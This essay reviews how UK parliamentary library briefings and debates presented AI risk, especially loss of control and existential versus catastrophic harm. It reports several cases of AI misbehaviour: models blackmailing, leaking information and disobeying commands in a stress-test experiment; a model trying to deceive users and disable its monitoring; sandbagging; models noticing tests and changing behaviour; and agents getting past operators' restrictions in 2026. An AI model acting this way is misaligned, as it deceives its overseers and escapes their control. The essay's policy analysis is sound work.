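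Rough describes the Institute's main role as testing new models before and after release "to address any potentially harmful capabilities". This makes the Institute sound more powerful than it is. It can find a harmful capability and help the developer deal with it, but only the developer can change the model or delay its release. The summary does not mention that testing is voluntary or that the Institute is not a regulator. It notes the name change briefly, without the government's reasons, so readers cannot tell whether the Institute's work changed too.

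The summary is better on legislation. Its main point, that Labour had not delivered the law it promised, was still true in early December, although the committee's report and Burnham's four principles have since changed the debate.

The dispute over access is a more serious omission because it was already public. The briefing is dated 12 October, the day Narayan said that testing would continue, and the Library put it online two days later. The briefing's summary describes the agents that escaped in the summer but not the models withheld in September.

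## How the Library presented existential and catastrophic risk

The Commons Library's August 2024 reading list, *Artificial intelligence*, discusses the gravest risks in the last three sentences of its summary, after opacity, bias and privacy. It notes that the government and others have considered "loss of control risks", and calls the debate about such "existential risks" and their likelihood "ongoing" and "contentious". The final sentence cites the view of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, that we should not lose sight of the harms from existing systems, as opposed to "futuristic" ones.

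There is a good case for that order, since in 2024 an MP was far more likely to hear from a constituent about an unexplained automated decision than about AI escaping human control. The choice to cite the Ada Lovelace Institute is harder to defend, because the Institute was making a point about priorities, and someone who thought extinction quite likely could agree with it. The summary names no expert who thinks extinction quite likely and none who has argued against that view. It cautions readers against giving the subject too much attention, but gives them no reason to think the danger is large or small.

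The phrase "such 'existential risks'" also conflates existential risk with catastrophic risk. An existential risk threatens human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's future, whereas a catastrophic risk involves harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity survives. An AI system that escaped control and disabled a country's power grid would cause a catastrophe without endangering the species. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave the two risks separate headings in its report on large language models (House of Lords, 2024). An MP who finds extinction far-fetched could read the Commons Library's sentence and dismiss loss of control as well.

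### Two ways of losing control

The House of Lords Library's January 2026 briefing on autonomous AI drew on the first International AI Safety Report to set out how people could lose control of AI passively, by ceasing to supervise it, even if it never resisted them. A system might make decisions too quickly, or in too complicated a way, for anyone to check. Staff might come to trust its answers too much, a tendency called automation bias. Competition also discourages supervision, because a firm that keeps people in charge of a process may lose business to a faster rival that does not.

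The Library's 2024 reading list put the "black box problem" first, as a matter of accountability, and loss of control last, as a matter for the future. This layout looks a little odd because opacity is one of the causes of passive loss of control. An official who cannot follow how a system reached its decision is already less able to correct it.

Active loss of control requires a system that works against its supervisors. Somebody might build one deliberately, to hurt others or to protect the system from interference. It could also arise by accident through misalignment, if developers set an objective that captures only part of what they want and the system pursues it in ways they never intended. The Lords Library cites an experiment in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave AI models harmless business goals in a fictional company. Under stress, the models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive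 information and disobeyed commands. A more capable system might hide what it was doing. It might also deliberately do badly in a test so that its developers underestimated it, which researchers call sandbagging.

Whether loss of control could lead to extinction depends on the AI system's goals and how much power it has. Some experts argue that it could become an existential risk if people gave a system control of weapons or financial systems, or if the system gained that control itself. Others point to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outcompete people at every cognitive task. The system would not need to be malicious to pose a risk. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2025 that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. He added that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film scenario.

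### Unlikely, or a distraction

Some sceptics think the danger is improbable. A system would need the ability to evade control, a tendency to use that ability and an opportunity. The Lords Library describes the pathways as theoretical and says nobody knows how quickly the necessary capabilities will develop, or whether AI systems would use them. The experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows that models can behave badly in a scenario built to put them under stress, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

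The reply is that researchers run such experiments to find failures before they cause harm, and that waiting for real failures is a poor plan if the worst would be permanent. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute wrote of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", which was quoted in a Lords debate the following month (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*).

Other critics object to the amount of attention catastrophic risk receives, rather than to estimates of its probability. In October 2023, Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that there was still too much focus on speculative catastrophe and too little on the harm AI was already doing. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had just told an audience at the Royal Society that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over. A few months later, the Lords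 Communications and Digital Committee found the government's view of AI safety too narrow, according to SCL, a body for technology lawyers. The committee wanted more attention to near-term security and societal risks. It also wanted Britain to do more to seize AI's opportunities.

Participants at Bletchley said governments can work on both present harms and catastrophic risks, which is the usual answer to the argument that the second distract from the first. The two camps' proposals overlap. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants compulsory testing of general-purpose systems before release, and powers for regulators to intervene when a model poses serious risks. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on developing superintelligence, also wants a law to regulate the most powerful systems. Still, the distraction argument has some force when staff and money are short, and bias did drop out of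 the AI Safety Institute's research agenda.

Before the Bletchley summit, a panel of eight people with differing views on AI risk commented on *Frontier AI*, the UK Government's discussion paper on capabilities and risks. The panel included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who have both warned about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist better known for criticising exaggerated claims about it. According to the acknowledgements, the paper represents neither government policy nor the panel's views, so it does not show what the panel agreed on.

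### The Westminster Hall debate of 10 December 2025

MPs debated AI safety at the end of 2025, and the Commons Library prepared a pack for the debate. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened it, defined AI safety more narrowly than the Library had, according to the transcript at Parallel Parliament (2025). For him, it concerned the possibility that AI could directly harm or kill people, through weapons, cyber-attacks, biological threats or "escaping human control". He promised MPs "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world".

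Mohamed's case for the last of these rested mainly on authority. He quoted Bengio, Stuart Russell (who wrote a standard AI textbook) and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who put the existential threat at "more than 50%". He also read out a May 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and industry leaders called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is impressive testimony, but it comes from people selected because they are worried. The statement doesn't give its signatories' estimates of the probability of extinction, and the number who signed doesn't show how many would have refused.

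Mohamed's examples of AI behaviour were uneven. He described CICERO, a system that Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy, which formed alliances and then broke them when that helped it. This shows that a system can learn to deceive in pursuit of a goal, but it is weaker evidence of a danger to humanity, since betrayal is a normal way to win at Diplomacy. His stronger example was a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed the month before. A Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's model against about 30 targets, and the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the intrusion on its own. However, this was a case of people misusing AI rather than losing control of it.

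Twelve backbenchers followed him, with about three minutes each, and only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru gave most of his speech to advanced systems escaping control. Lake said tests by Apollo Research had found an OpenAI model trying to deceive users and disable its monitoring. He wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could develop it safely, and asked Britain to convene the major powers to discuss it. Labour's Sarah Russell said people didn't have to be catastrophists to worry about putting poorly understood models into military hardware, and then turned to gender bias. Most of the others talked about chatbots, deepfakes, fraud, copyright and children, so the debate's mix of topics was much like that of the Library's reading list.

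Two members came closer to a rebuttal. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, said that today's AI was different from any future general AI, and that most of the harms MPs had described were old ones that the technology made quicker and easier. He wanted Parliament to regulate what people did with AI. Ben Spencer, a Conservative, acknowledged that colleagues had raised existential risk, but thought it naive to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI. His argument counts against Lake's remedy but doesn't show that the risk is smaller, and if he is right, anyone who shares Lake's fears has more reason to worry.

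Replying for the government in Westminster Hall, Kanishka Narayan did not take up extinction or loss of control. He said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and praised the Institute's work on cyber and biological risks. He told Lake that Britain was working closely with its allies on security standards and norms for frontier AI. He did address loss of control a week later, in a written answer headed *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*. He said that models might behave in unintended ways, that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously, and that the risk "warrants close attention".

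Nobody in the debate mentioned the Library's pack, though members may have used it without saying so, as they often do with briefings. The only Library paper anyone cited was the source of Mohamed's electricity figures, probably the data centres briefing in the House of Commons Library list or an earlier version of it. He relied on other help, including PauseAI's, for what he said about the threat to humanity.

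The House of Lords followed a similar pattern. Lord Fairfax, opening the debate of 8 January 2026 for which the Lords Library had written its briefing, called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He had support from ControlAI, as did the peer who opened the debate on superintelligent AI three weeks later. One side had therefore helped to prepare the member who opened each of these debates. This is not improper, and campaigners often know their subject well.

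### Whether experts still agree

The Lords Library's January briefing is unusually firm about expert opinion: "Experts agree that AI systems are currently not capable of undermining human control." Its footnote cites the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 and an update from that October. The briefing immediately qualifies the claim by adding that some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the relevant abilities, that the Institute had found some of these abilities were improving, and that experts disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk.

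This is much more useful to a member with ten minutes to prepare than being told that a debate is contentious, because it shows that the specialists were close to agreement about the present and disagreed mainly about the future. Unfortunately, the part about the present soon went out of date.

The second International AI Safety Report came out less than a month after the debate. According to techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*, it found that some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Much of the confidence about what AI systems cannot do comes from tests, so this finding weakens the evidence for the Lords Library's sentence but does not contradict it. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* explains that the report recommended several layers of protection. Developers would evaluate a model's capabilities,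 work out in advance how things might go wrong, and report incidents.

OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the escape on 4 September and asked how confident the government was in developers' safety testing. Three days later, Narayan updated MPs and described a common pattern in the summer's incidents. Operators gave an agent a task, usually with some rules or details about its environment, and left it to work for hours or days, deciding on its own how to proceed.

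The Lords Library probably used "undermining human control" to mean something closer to escaping that control for good. In that sense its sentence still holds, because in each case the operators found out what had happened and reported it. But a busy peer would be more likely to take the phrase to mean getting past the restrictions that people have set, and in that sense the sentence was out of date by July. By November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

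A sceptic could fairly say that the agents were only doing their jobs, badly, in a poorly contained test. That description is also very close to what researchers mean by misalignment. The argument for active loss of control has only ever required a machine that pursues a goal by means its operators would have forbidden, whether or not it wants to be free.

### The estimates and the October 2026 briefing

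The possibility of disaster came up at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, in the exchange between Ed Davey and Andy Burnham that also covered the model withheld from the Institute. The report published by AJ Bell quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of catastrophe at "greater than 10%". A government spokesperson said that no country could tackle the risks of AI alone and that Britain would base its policy on evidence.

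A two-sided account would put Hubinger and Hinton on the same side, although Hubinger's figure could be far below the one Mohamed had quoted from Hinton. Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thinks it probably won't happen, but may still want the government to act, just as most people would close a bridge that had a one in ten chance of collapse. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how small a risk would justify intervention, and at what cost. A briefing that reports only whether experts think disaster is "likely" will leave out that disagreement.

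The Commons Library's wording had changed by the time Rough completed the briefing on AI safety, dated 12 October. Its opening paragraph explains that AI safety means ensuring systems are "aligned with human values", the idea at the centre of the argument about loss of control, although superintelligence still comes last among the risks. The 2024 reading list described only the existential debate as contentious, whereas Rough reports "ongoing disagreements" about the risks of AI in general. This is fairer because it no longer singles out one concern as disputed. Rough links to a paper on the disagreements from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, rather than to a campaign group.

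"Ongoing disagreements" could describe an evenly split profession or one with only a few dissenters. The Lords Library is similarly vague about superintelligence. It says there is "debate" about whether such a system could pose an existential risk, and its footnote cites an article by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and another by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, with a headline that calls the fears overdone. The footnote shows that each view has at least one defender, but not how widely each is held. Select committees face the same problem when they choose witnesses. The session recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) had two, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, and Roman Yampolskiy, who has long argued that nobody will be able to control superintelligence.

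On 13 October, the day after the date on Rough's briefing, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they had left over safety concerns. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) says that representatives of four leading AI companies gave evidence next. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, spoke afterwards of "catastrophic risks that lie ahead". An MP who consulted the Library to find out how many specialists shared that fear would have learned only that they disagreed. The Library could say more without taking a side by reporting a survey of AI researchers along with its response rate, or by separating what the International AI Safety Report's contributors agree on from what they dispute.
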